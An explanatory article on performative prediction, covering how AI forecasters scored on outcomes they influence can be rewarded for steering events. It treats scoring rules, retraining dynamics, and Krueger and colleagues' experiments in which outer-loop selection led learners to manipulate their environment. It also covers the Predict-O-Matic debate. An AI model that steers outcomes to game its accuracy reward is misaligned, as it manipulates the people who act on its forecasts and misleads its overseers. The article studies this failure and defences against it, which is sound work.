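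A score-maximising forecaster can be unsafe to use even where exactly one forecast is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the event's probability is 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts p up to 80%, and stays at 80% for higher ones. The only correct forecast is the fixed point, 80%, which has an expected score of 0.68. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the probability falls to 2.4% and the expected score rises to 0.952. This forecast is nearly accurate, but it makes the event almost 78 percentage points less likely than the correct forecast would have. As the response slope (0.97 here) approaches 1, the highest-scoring forecast can be almost 100 percentage points from the fixed point under any strictly proper scoring rule.

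### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on the response slope, the forecaster's stake in the event, and how sharply the scoring rule penalises misstatements. The stake is the difference between the forecaster's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.92 if the concert sells out and −0.28 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's stake in a sell-out is 1.2. One can measure the rule's sharpness by how fast the stake changes as the forecast rises. For the quadratic score, this sharpness is always 4.

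Suppose the forecaster raises its forecast by a tiny amount d. The event becomes more likely by the slope times d, which is worth that amount times the stake. The forecast also moves further from the truth, which costs the sharpness times the current error times d. At the best forecast these must balance, so

error = slope × stake ÷ sharpness.

For the concert this gives 0.25 × 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.075, the gap between the published 80% and the actual 72.5%. If the best forecast is 0% or 100%, the formula gives only an upper limit on the gap, because the forecaster may have reached the end of the probability scale before reaching a balance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for any number of outcomes.

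Under the quadratic score, the stake divided by the sharpness is never more than 0.5, so the error on a yes-or-no event is at most half the response slope. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope. With a slope of 0.25, the error is at most 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic score and about 5.6 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore protects better against inaccurate forecasts, but both scores reward steering.

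Oesterheld and colleagues state the quadratic limit as α/√2 because they measure the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, any error in the probability of its happening comes with an equal error in the probability of its not happening, so this distance is √2 times the error in the event's probability alone. In numerical tests on straight-line reaction functions, they found that for slopes up to 0.5, some fixed point produces an error as large as the limit. If the concert's fixed point were 83.3%, for example, a forecaster facing a slope of 0.25 would publish 100%, and the concert would sell out 87.5% of the time.

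Above a slope of 0.5, more influence leads to smaller errors. The quadratic score then rewards predictability so strongly that the forecaster always publishes 0% or 100%, and a larger slope brings the outcome closer to the published forecast. With a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point just above 50%, it publishes 100% and the event happens about 95% of the time. The forecast is off by only 5 points, although publishing it moved the event's probability about 45 points from the fixed point.

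### Scoring rules that force near-honesty

The error depends on the stake divided by the sharpness, so a better rule would make this ratio small for every forecast. Such rules exist for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose stake grows as e^(Kp), where p is the forecast and K is a constant. Its sharpness is K times its stake, so the ratio is always 1/K and the error is at most the slope of the reaction function divided by K. If that slope stays below a known limit, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a large enough K.

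The drawback is that the penalty for a misstatement then varies enormously with the true probability. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope is at most 0.25, K must be 25. A misstatement when the true probability is 90% is then penalised about 485 million times as heavily as an equal misstatement at 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could realistically pay a human expert on such a scale, and that an AI model trained this way might predict poorly wherever the penalties were small.

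They also prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. The argument uses steep reaction functions in which a higher forecast makes the event less likely. If the forecaster has a positive stake in the event, it gains by lowering its forecast to make the event more likely. To prevent this, the rule must give noticeably smaller stakes to slightly lower forecasts. A fixed point could lie almost anywhere, so the stake has to grow by some minimum percentage over every short stretch of the scale, and this compounds into exponential growth. For example, if the slope could be as large as 1 and the permitted error is one point, the stake must grow by at least half every two points, or about 130-fold over 24 points.

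A forecaster can steer the outcome even when its forecasts are nearly honest. The bank has three fixed points, and under the exponential rule a correct forecast earns more the higher it is, so the forecaster would publish a forecast very close to 90% and cause a probable run. A mirror-image rule, with the largest stakes near 0%, would lead it to publish about 10%. Under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between two others, such as 60%, earns less than at least one of them. A designer can therefore change which outcome the forecaster favours, but can't make it indifferent among all three.

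With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the newspaper forecasts whether a bank will survive alone, merge or fail. Each possible forecast is a point on a triangular map, and the height at that point is the expected score for a correct forecast there. The corners are high because one outcome is certain at each. The forecaster can now misstate the probabilities by moving its report along a contour line, where the height stays the same. If readers react by moving the real probabilities uphill, the forecaster's expected score rises.

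The exponential rule works for two outcomes because the map is then a single line with no sideways direction, so any misstatement changes the stakes. On the triangular map, the stakes point uphill, almost at right angles to a sideways misstatement, so such a misstatement loses little score compared with what the uphill movement gains. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because it increases the loss and the gain in proportion.

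This theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but the minimum error it establishes is small. With a slope of 0.25, the construction in the proof rules out only guarantees tighter than about a fifth of a point moved from one outcome to another. For small slopes, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to the slope. Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules, even when the forecaster gives a separate probability for each way people might respond.

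### Errors in simulated worlds

To see how large errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes. For each outcome, they drew a random probability distribution to serve as the real probabilities if the forecaster announced that outcome as certain. For a less certain forecast, the real probabilities were the average of these five distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They then searched each world for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score, and dropped 52 worlds in which the search took more than two minutes.

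In the remaining 948 worlds, the average distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.100, about the same as moving 7 points of probability from one outcome to another. The average distance to the fixed point was 0.152, or about 11 points. These averages are higher than the typical case because a minority of worlds had large errors. Inaccuracy was below 0.076 in half the worlds and above 0.138 in a quarter.

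The strength of the forecast's influence on the outcome explained only part of this variation, with a correlation with inaccuracy of about 0.31. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from a uniform forecast, which gives each outcome 20%. This fits the formula for two outcomes, in which the forecaster has no stake at 50% and a larger one as its forecast becomes more confident. The general limit on the error was far above the actual error in most of these worlds, exceeding it by 0.404 on average.

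The simulations show that substantial errors can be common when forecasts have strong influence, even without a specially constructed reaction function. The figures are not estimates for real forecasters, few of whose forecasts have as much influence as the simulated ones. In these worlds, announcing one outcome instead of another gave completely unrelated results, so the influence was not mainly self-fulfilling. The reactions were also linear, which rules out the multiple fixed points found in the bank-run function.

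### What the forecaster has to know

All these results assume that the forecaster correctly models its own influence, or at least acts on a definite estimate of it. A wrong estimate can lead to a poor score. If the newspaper's system predicted that readers would follow the bank-run function but they ignored the forecast, the chance of a run would stay at 10%, and publishing 100% would score −0.8.

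Learning the reaction function is harder than finding a fixed point. A forecaster can check a fixed point by publishing that one forecast and seeing what happens, but to confirm that a forecast is optimal, it must also know what would have happened after all the others. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) therefore describes the search for an optimum as requiring the forecaster to explore the whole range of possible responses, even when those responses vary smoothly.

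Cautious exploration may miss the highest-scoring forecast. Suppose the newspaper's system starts at 10% and makes small changes, keeping those that raise its average score. It will drift down to about 3% and stop, because any small change from there lowers the score. It would have to try a wide range of lower-scoring forecasts before discovering that 100% scores higher. If it started above about 52%, the same procedure would take it to 100%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that this kind of local search can settle on poor solutions, and describe methods that explore more widely. For a newspaper, wider exploration could mean publishing alarming forecasts about a bank to see what depositors do.

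A forecaster with a good model of its readers could avoid these trials. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who can simulate the response in enough detail can train a nearly optimal model without testing it on the real world. Records of earlier forecasts and their outcomes may also reveal the response, but only if the forecasts varied in a suitable way. For example, if the newspaper always published a smooth function of the bank's finances, the records may not show whether weak finances or gloomy forecasts caused the runs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that suitably randomized forecasts make it possible to separate the two effects, so randomizing forecasts to measure a forecaster's influence could also give the forecaster the information it needs to steer outcomes.

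## How repeated retraining reaches self-fulfilling forecasts without seeking them

A forecaster can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without any model of its readers, by repeatedly adjusting its forecasts to match outcomes. Suppose the newspaper covers a large group of similar banks, and each quarter it publishes one figure for the chance that a bank in the group will face a run. Depositors react to the figure, the staff count how many banks had runs, and the AI system adopts the observed share as its next figure. This last step is called retraining, and developers do it routinely because old data go out of date. Nothing in the process records that the published figure affected the count, so the system treats runs as events its forecasts don't influence, as a weather model treats rainfall.

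### Two starting points for the same banks

Suppose the depositors follow the bank-run function, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and the group is so large that the observed share of runs equals f(p). If the newspaper's first figure is 20%, the three brackets are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.7. Their product is 0.028, so the share of runs is 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.028 = 15.8%, which becomes the next figure. If the first figure is 70%, the brackets are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2, their product is −0.012, and the share of runs is 0.7 + 1.5 × 0.012 = 71.8%. Repeating the calculation gives:

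| Quarter | Published figure, starting at 20% | Published figure, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 78.1% |
| 6 | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| 7 | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 88.0% |
| Limit | 10% | 90% |

Both columns have the same banks, depositors and retraining method. Only the first figure differs, and it determines whether one bank in ten or nine in ten has a run. In the right-hand column, runs exceed the forecast every quarter, but never by more than about 2.2 points. The model's own corrections were making conditions worse, but an analyst would probably conclude that conditions were worsening on their own and that the model was slightly slow to catch up.

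The first forecast usually comes from old records. A system trained on calm years, when 10% of banks had runs, would publish 10% and stay there. One trained on records of a panic, when 65% of banks had runs, would start at 65%, above the unstable fixed point at 60%, and climb to 90%, even if the panic was over.

Luck can also decide the outcome, because a real newspaper would observe only a limited number of banks. If it covered 100 banks and published 62%, the true chance of a run would be 62.4%, but the observed share would fall below 60% about three times in ten. Later figures would then tend to drift down to 10% instead of up to 90%.

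### Performative stability

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named the end point of repeated retraining "performative stability" in 2020, in the paper that founded the study of performative prediction. A model, like a single forecast, is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model has a lower expected loss, with those data held fixed. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged.

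For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. If p is a fixed point, then f(p), the probability of the event once the forecast p is published, equals p. With that probability held fixed, a proper rule gives its best expected score to the report p, so p is stable. Conversely, if p is stable, it is the best report when the event has probability f(p). Under a strictly proper rule, the only best report is then f(p), so p = f(p). Treutlein and Hudson (2023) give this proof in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* and point out that retraining a forecast in this way amounts to applying f repeatedly.

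A model that covers many cases can be stable without being right about any of them, because it only has to do at least as well as other models of the same kind. If half the banks are sound and half are shaky, a single figure for the whole group can be stable and still be wrong for every bank.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A developer can check for stability by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model to them, and seeing whether the new one does better. If it doesn't, the developer has no reason based on those data to change the model, but the data also don't show what would have happened if a different model had been in use.

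### Treating the outcome as fixed

Most modern systems learn by small adjustments instead of complete refits. The software calculates the gradient, which is how the score would change if the forecast rose slightly, and moves the forecast in the direction that improves the score. One term in this calculation determines whether the process leads to a fixed point or to steering.

Write q for the probability of a run. The expected quadratic score is then 1 − 2p² + 4pq − 2q. If p rises while q stays fixed, the score changes at a rate of 4(q − p). If q rises while p stays fixed, it changes at a rate of 4p − 2, which is the forecaster's stake in the event. Since q is really f(p), and moves by the response slope α for each unit of p, the full rate of change is

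4(f(p) − p) + α(4p − 2).

A system that follows only the first term raises its forecast when runs are more common than it predicted, lowers it when they are less common, and stops when f(p) = p. The second term rewards steering the outcome. At the fixed point of 90%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.64 × 1.6, or about 1.02, so a system that followed both terms would keep raising its forecast towards 100%.

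Programmers can remove the second term with a stop-gradient, which makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when computing the gradient. Treutlein and Hudson show that for any smooth proper scoring rule, the remaining gradient is f(p) − p multiplied by the rule's sharpness at p. If the sharpness is above zero, this gradient is zero only at fixed points, where f(p) = p.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same effect even if nobody inserts the stop-gradient instruction. By the time the software updates the forecast, the data file already contains a 1 if the run happened or a 0 if it did not. The gradient is 4(1 − p) for a 1 and −4p for a 0. A 1 occurs with probability f(p), so the average gradient is 4(f(p) − p), exactly as in the stop-gradient version. The influence term is missing because changing the forecast cannot alter a recorded outcome.

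Training on the same outcomes in a different way can still teach a system to steer them. Treutlein and Hudson describe a system that tries random forecasts, learns the average score each earns, and then picks the one with the highest average. Those averages include each forecast's effect on the outcome, so the system would end up at the performatively optimal forecast. A search over training methods that keeps whichever earns the best total score can also bring back the missing term for this effect, though less visibly.

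Treutlein and Hudson also consider a model whose beliefs account for its own influence on events. If it was trained on historical data, which it could not affect, it may have learned to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to change outcomes. When its forecast can affect the event, its beliefs about the event depend on the forecast it is about to give. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game in which one part of the system adjusts the forecast to fit the beliefs, another adjusts the beliefs to fit the forecast, and the only equilibria are fixed points.

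This kind of training doesn't guarantee a safe forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson note that a model may pursue some other objective on new questions even if training rewarded the right one. A model that behaves as intended can still settle on a harmful fixed point, since the starting point and the details of the search determine which fixed point it reaches.

### When retraining converges

Retraining need not settle anywhere. The 2020 paper gave conditions under which it does, using three quantities that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in a simplified proof:

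- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. It measures the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least total shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around the best model. High curvature means that a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.
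- The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

These conditions simplify for a single probability. The quadratic score corresponds to a loss of 2(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient is 4(p − y), so γ and β are both 4, and ε is the largest absolute value of the response slope. Retraining therefore converges from any starting forecast if the absolute value of the slope never exceeds some fixed limit below 1. For the concert with a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point of 70%, a forecaster that starts at 90% will publish 75%, then 71.25%, then about 70.3%.

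The bank-run function's slope reaches about 1.25, so the theorem doesn't apply, and its conclusion that there is only one stable forecast would be false here. Retraining still converges to forecasts near 10% and 90%, because a slope with absolute value below 1 at a fixed point is enough for convergence from nearby forecasts.

Retraining in small steps can converge even when refitting completely does not. Suppose commuters react so strongly that f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster that starts at 90% and refits completely each time will keep alternating between 90% and 10%. If it moves only a quarter of the way to the latest result each time, it will publish 90%, 70%, 60% and 55%, and approach the correct figure of 50%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that sufficiently small gradient steps converge near a fixed point whenever the slope of f there is below 1, however steeply negative it is, so retraining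 can find correct forecasts even when forecasts are strongly self-defeating.

The 2020 paper also showed that retraining can fail if any one of its three assumptions is dropped. The assumption that causes the most trouble in practice is that the data respond smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that this is false whenever people act on a cut-off, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. The data also jump at a cut-off on the road where every commuter stays at home if the forecast is 50% or more. Complete refitting there alternates between forecasts of 10% and 90% and is wrong by 80 points each time.

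### What later work has added

Neural networks don't meet the 2020 conditions because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters, meaning it does not curve upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions, and measures sensitivity by how far the data shift when those predictions change. If the predictions influence the data weakly enough, retraining again converges to a stable model. Its predictions are unique, though different parameters may produce them.

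Stronger influence makes a single stable model much harder to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly. Any procedure that works by fitting models to the resulting data, including one cleverer than repeated retraining, may need exponentially many fits. The difficulty comes from adjusting many parameters at once. For a single probability with a continuous reaction function, a forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

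Randomizing among several models avoids this difficulty. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study no-regret algorithms, learning methods whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that picking at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, however people respond to predictions. Stable here means that no single model would have done better on average on the same data. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* extends the use of mixtures to systems that learn which actions to take.

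A stable mixture can be much less accurate than a fixed point. Suppose the forecaster on the road with the cut-off publishes the average of all past results instead of the latest one. Starting from 90%, it publishes 10%, 50%, about 37%, 50%, 42% and so on, approaching 50%. In the long run, jams happen on half of all mornings, and no constant forecast would have scored better on that record. But the chance of a jam on any particular morning is either 10% or 90%, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 40 points. Treutlein and Hudson use a stricter standard, which compares the forecaster with an expert who knows the true probability after each forecast. To meet it, a forecaster's average error must shrink to zero, which is impossible on this road.

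Finding a stable mixture may also require a company to release many models, which is slow. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of releases their newer method needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of releases. They also prove that if the loss meets the 2020 conditions and εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can get one stable model by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture.

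### Stable forecasts can score badly

The 2020 paper proves that the distance between a stable model and a performatively optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. If the distance is d, the curvature of the loss makes the optimal model's loss on the stable model's data at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. But the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. The change from the stable model's data to the optimal model's must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2. That change can lower the loss by at most Lεd, so d is at most 2Lε/γ.

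For a probability under the quadratic score, L is 2 and γ is 4, so the gap between the stable and optimal forecasts is at most the largest absolute slope of the response. In the concert example, the slope is 0.25, which allows a gap of up to 25 points, and the actual gap is 10, since the stable forecast is 70% and the optimal one is 80%. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the slope is 0.97, the stable forecast is 80% and the optimal one is 0%. Retraining and steering therefore lead to similar forecasts when the forecast has a weak influence on the outcome, but may lead to opposite ones when the influence is strong.

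Retraining can even converge to the forecast with the worst expected score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where this happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. It can also happen with a single probability. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign with a published forecast of p succeeds with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, because backers prefer campaigns they expect to succeed. A forecaster that starts at 90% and keeps refitting will publish 82%, 75.6%, 70.5% and so on, approaching the only fixed point, 50%. Its expected score falls from 0.69 towards 0.50, the lowest possible here. A system that steered the outcome to maximise its expected score would publish 0% or 100% and score 0.80 on average.

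This is strong evidence that plain retraining doesn't seek its effects, since a process that maximized its score would not keep lowering it. Retraining keeps forecasts that confirm themselves and changes all the others, regardless of how well they score.

Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which the stable prediction does not depend on how strongly predictions influence the outcome. Suppose the outcome always averages 10, but its standard deviation (a measure of scatter) is half of whatever the model predicts. Retraining settles on 10, with an average squared error of 25. Predicting 8 would be off by 2 on average but would reduce the scatter, lowering the average squared error to 20. If the average were 100, the error would be 2,500 for the stable prediction of 100 and 2,000 for a prediction of 80, so the extra error from the stable prediction has no upper limit as the average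 grows.

### Calibration and poor equilibria

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Perdomo's method for finding such a forecaster chooses each forecast so that errors don't build up on any of the chosen tests, such as the average error among a certain group of people. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules the method used along the way. Its remaining error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, about as fast as it would if forecasts didn't influence outcomes. Perdomo also proved that a forecaster that passes suitable tests is performatively stable under the squared loss.

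A simple example of Perdomo's shows how little this can be worth. Suppose an event happens with a probability one point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p ≤ 0.5, and f(p) = p − 0.01 if p > 0.5.

No single forecast is correct, because the event's actual frequency always differs from the forecast by one percentage point. But a forecaster can choose at random between 50% and a figure very slightly higher. The event then happens 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and just over 49% of the time after the higher one, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average. As the two figures move closer together, the mixture passes every test that doesn't change abruptly between them. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%, so it explains none of the variation in what happens.

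A forecast of 0% would have an average squared error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. A forecast of 100% would have the same error, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. The calibrated forecaster keeps the event as unpredictable as possible, although either of these forecasts would make it almost perfectly predictable.

Retraining leads to the same result. If the forecaster starts at 20%, it publishes 21%, then 22%, and so on up to 50%, after which it alternates between 50% and 51%. If it starts at 90%, it drops by a point each round until it reaches the same alternation. Its forecasts are never off by more than a point, yet they make a fairly predictable event about as likely to happen as not.

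An auditor who also checks how much variation the forecasts explain, as Perdomo's example might suggest, can still miss the problem. Suppose a country has 500 banks in the north and 500 in the south, all alike, and depositors respond to the figure for their own region according to the bank-run function. Because of an error in its early data, the newspaper's system starts at 20% for the north and 70% for the south. After enough retraining, it publishes 10% and 90%, and about 50 northern banks and 450 southern ones have runs. The forecasts are calibrated in both regions and explain 64% of the variation in which banks have runs. The system appears to have found a real weakness in southern banks, even though its own first figures created the entire difference between the regions.

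Even a long record of good calibration therefore can't rule out a bad self-fulfilling equilibrium, because each new quarter of data comes from that same equilibrium. To discover the alternative, someone would have to withhold the southern figure or change it substantially. If the newspaper published 85% instead of 90%, about 86.4% of southern banks would have runs, and further retraining would return the figure to 90%. Retraining would lower the share of southern banks with runs to 10% only if the published figure were below 60%, which would look like a gross error against the record.

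## How training can turn a side effect into a goal, and how to detect it

Retraining moves a forecast towards whatever happened last time, so a forecast that confirms itself can persist even if it scores poorly. Steering the outcome gives a forecast an advantage only if a person or program also compares models or forecasts by results that their own publication influenced, and keeps the ones that did better. A forecast kept because of its effect on readers is sought, even if nobody intended that.

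Suppose a developer has two versions of a forecasting system for the group of banks whose depositors follow the bank-run function. One version publishes a 10% chance of a run, and the other publishes 100%. If the developer tests them on old records in which 10% of banks had runs, the first scores far better, so the developer keeps it. If each version instead publishes its figure for its own set of banks for a year, the second scores better under the same scoring rule, by 0.892 to 0.82, because its figure causes most of the runs it predicts. The developer then keeps the second version.

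### Where the comparison can happen

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. If the reward is an accuracy score and people read the model's forecasts before the outcomes are known, a self-fulfilling forecast receives the same reward as one that would have been right anyway.

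Training rewards steering much less when it compares forecasts on the same outcome. Suppose the newspaper's system wavers between 89% and 91%. If the training program tries each figure on separate banks, 91% scores about 0.020 higher because it makes the outcome slightly more predictable, and the system drifts upwards. But many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to one question and rewards each for beating the group's average. If the newspaper publishes one of the two figures and the program scores both against the same banks, the gap shrinks to about 0.0005, in favour of whichever figure was published. Choosing the published figure at random then leaves almost no upward pull.

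Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and pick one to release. Forecasts cannot have influenced the outcomes if developers pick by accuracy on past events, but picking by accuracy after release repeats the comparison between 10% and 100%. Chance makes similar versions hard to tell apart. If outcomes are independent, a developer would need about 340 banks for each version to tell 100% from 10% with reasonable confidence, and about 4,400 to tell 91% from 89%. Population-based training automates the choice by running many learners side by side and repeatedly replacing the worst with copies of the best.

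An A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, may compare predictions of the same outcome or of separate outcomes. If half of a newspaper's readers see one model's forecast for a bank and half see another's, both models are scored on the same outcome. A study app that predicts whether each user will finish a course has a separate outcome for every user, so the version that leads more users to finish, or to give up, can appear more accurate.

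Customers can also select for self-fulfilling predictions, without any action by the firms' engineers. Suppose two firms forecast the chance of a run on the same bank, one at 90% and the other at 10%, and depositors follow only the first. The chance of a run becomes 90%, so the first firm's score averages 0.82 and the second's −0.46. Customers who drop the less accurate firm reward the one that depositors already believed.

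The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose would exclude all of these routes.

### How developers train language-model forecasters

When a model answers a question about last March, its answer cannot affect what happened then. Every possible answer is scored against the same outcome, so training cannot reward the model for influencing it. Other people's forecasts may have affected that outcome, and the model may still learn to recognise such cases.

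Most language-model forecasters from 2025 and 2026 with documented training methods learn this way. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review earlier systems that learn from real outcomes and find that they used only questions that had already resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained one of these systems, a 14-billion-parameter model, on news headlines and questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Jeen and colleagues trained another, with 120 billion parameters, on about 10,000 past questions.

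Later systems search for their own evidence, which makes the outcome harder to hide from the model but gives the model no influence over it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and blocked web pages from after each question's cut-off date. The model slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost, so training on past questions need not reduce accuracy. *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs its agent to treat a set date as today and ignore any memory of how the event turned out, which only makes sense for past events. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) hides later information from the model and rewards it with a proper scoring rule, which also suggests training on past events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates its training questions from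 daily news, so it probably uses past events too.

FutureWorld trains models on live questions. At 20:00 each day, the system collects questions that should resolve by the following day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

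Unlike past questions, these are still open when the model answers, so a forecast could in principle affect the outcome. A forecast that stays in a database until the next evening still can't change what anyone does. But if an operator published the forecasts each evening, the same program could begin to reward influence without any change to its code. How much it did so would depend on whether it compared answers scored against the same outcome, and on whether readers could affect that outcome, which they can't when the question is about the temperature in Dallas.

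Han and colleagues also describe a live system by the company UniPat AI that grades the model's process against a written rubric rather than the outcome. This removes the direct reward for making a forecast come true, but it rewards whatever the rubric measures.

Training on resolved questions prevents self-fulfilling predictions from being rewarded during training, but not afterward. A developer may still choose among finished models by their record on live questions, and clients may choose among developers in the same way.

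### What an outer loop changed in an early experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simulations that adding a selection step to training can make a learner steer outcomes when it otherwise wouldn't. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner doesn't respond to it, and "revealed" if the training method lets the learner pick it up.

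In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance on the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the other number easy to predict next time.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test and kept predicting close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, which periodically replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. The loop was meant to tune the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, but it also copied the learners' parameters. With large populations, the learners often came to make the false prediction, even though the scoring had not changed. A learner that went above 0.5 by chance had easier numbers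 to predict afterwards, so the outer loop copied it.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always defect. It did so without an outer loop, but often cooperated with one. This failure became more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusual learner, and with shorter gaps between rounds of copying.

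The incentive can be revealed without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, had no outer loop and still failed. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last move, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, when rewards were higher. Its estimate for the current move therefore included the benefit of the previous one. A newspaper that left each figure in place for weeks and learned each figure's average score could make the same mistake.

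Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one learner sacrifices accuracy to make its surroundings more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced bad behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

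The remedy failed in a third, more realistic simulation. A news site predicted which kind of article each visitor would click and put that kind at the top, which made the visitor more interested in the topic. Visitors who disliked the top article tended to stop coming. These effects were built into the simulation, so the audience changed under any training method, usually until only one type of visitor remained. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and altered visitors' interests more. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, it produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below, so apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect.

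This early result comes from very small learners. The agent in the second test had a single adjustable parameter, and the news site used a one-layer network. The experiments show that the mechanism exists, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often a modern language model would fail.

### Seeking without a reward for it

Some researchers worry that a capable forecaster could seek self-fulfilling predictions even if training never rewarded it for influence. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the idea well known. A company builds a powerful prediction machine, and its staff argue about whether the machine will manipulate events. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

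1. To be accurate about people, a forecaster must allow for how they will react to its own forecasts.
2. On some questions, several different forecasts would be correct once published.
3. Something in the forecaster must therefore determine which of them it gives.
4. Training kept whatever scored well, so the forecaster will pick the correct forecast with the best expected score.

The bank-run function is an example of the second premise, and the third follows from it if the forecaster reaches a fixed point. People dispute the first and last premises.

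*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (John Maxwell, 2019) argues against the first, saying that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. A model might contain the information that a newspaper's forecaster influences depositors without connecting that forecaster to the prediction it is computing. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models, and that a model which already contains machinery for making predictions would be simpler if it reused that machinery to represent itself. Neither had experimental evidence to settle the disagreement.

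The reply to the fourth premise is that gradient training on recorded outcomes does not reward a system for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a system writes a scenario for each coming week, and readers make whatever it writes come true. It writes a turbulent week 70% of the time and a quiet one 30% of the time. Quiet weeks are easier to describe accurately, so a system that sought accuracy would write more of them. But the records contain the same mix of weeks that the system already writes, so training only makes its descriptions of each kind more accurate. The mix may drift by chance, but training does not push it towards quiet weeks.

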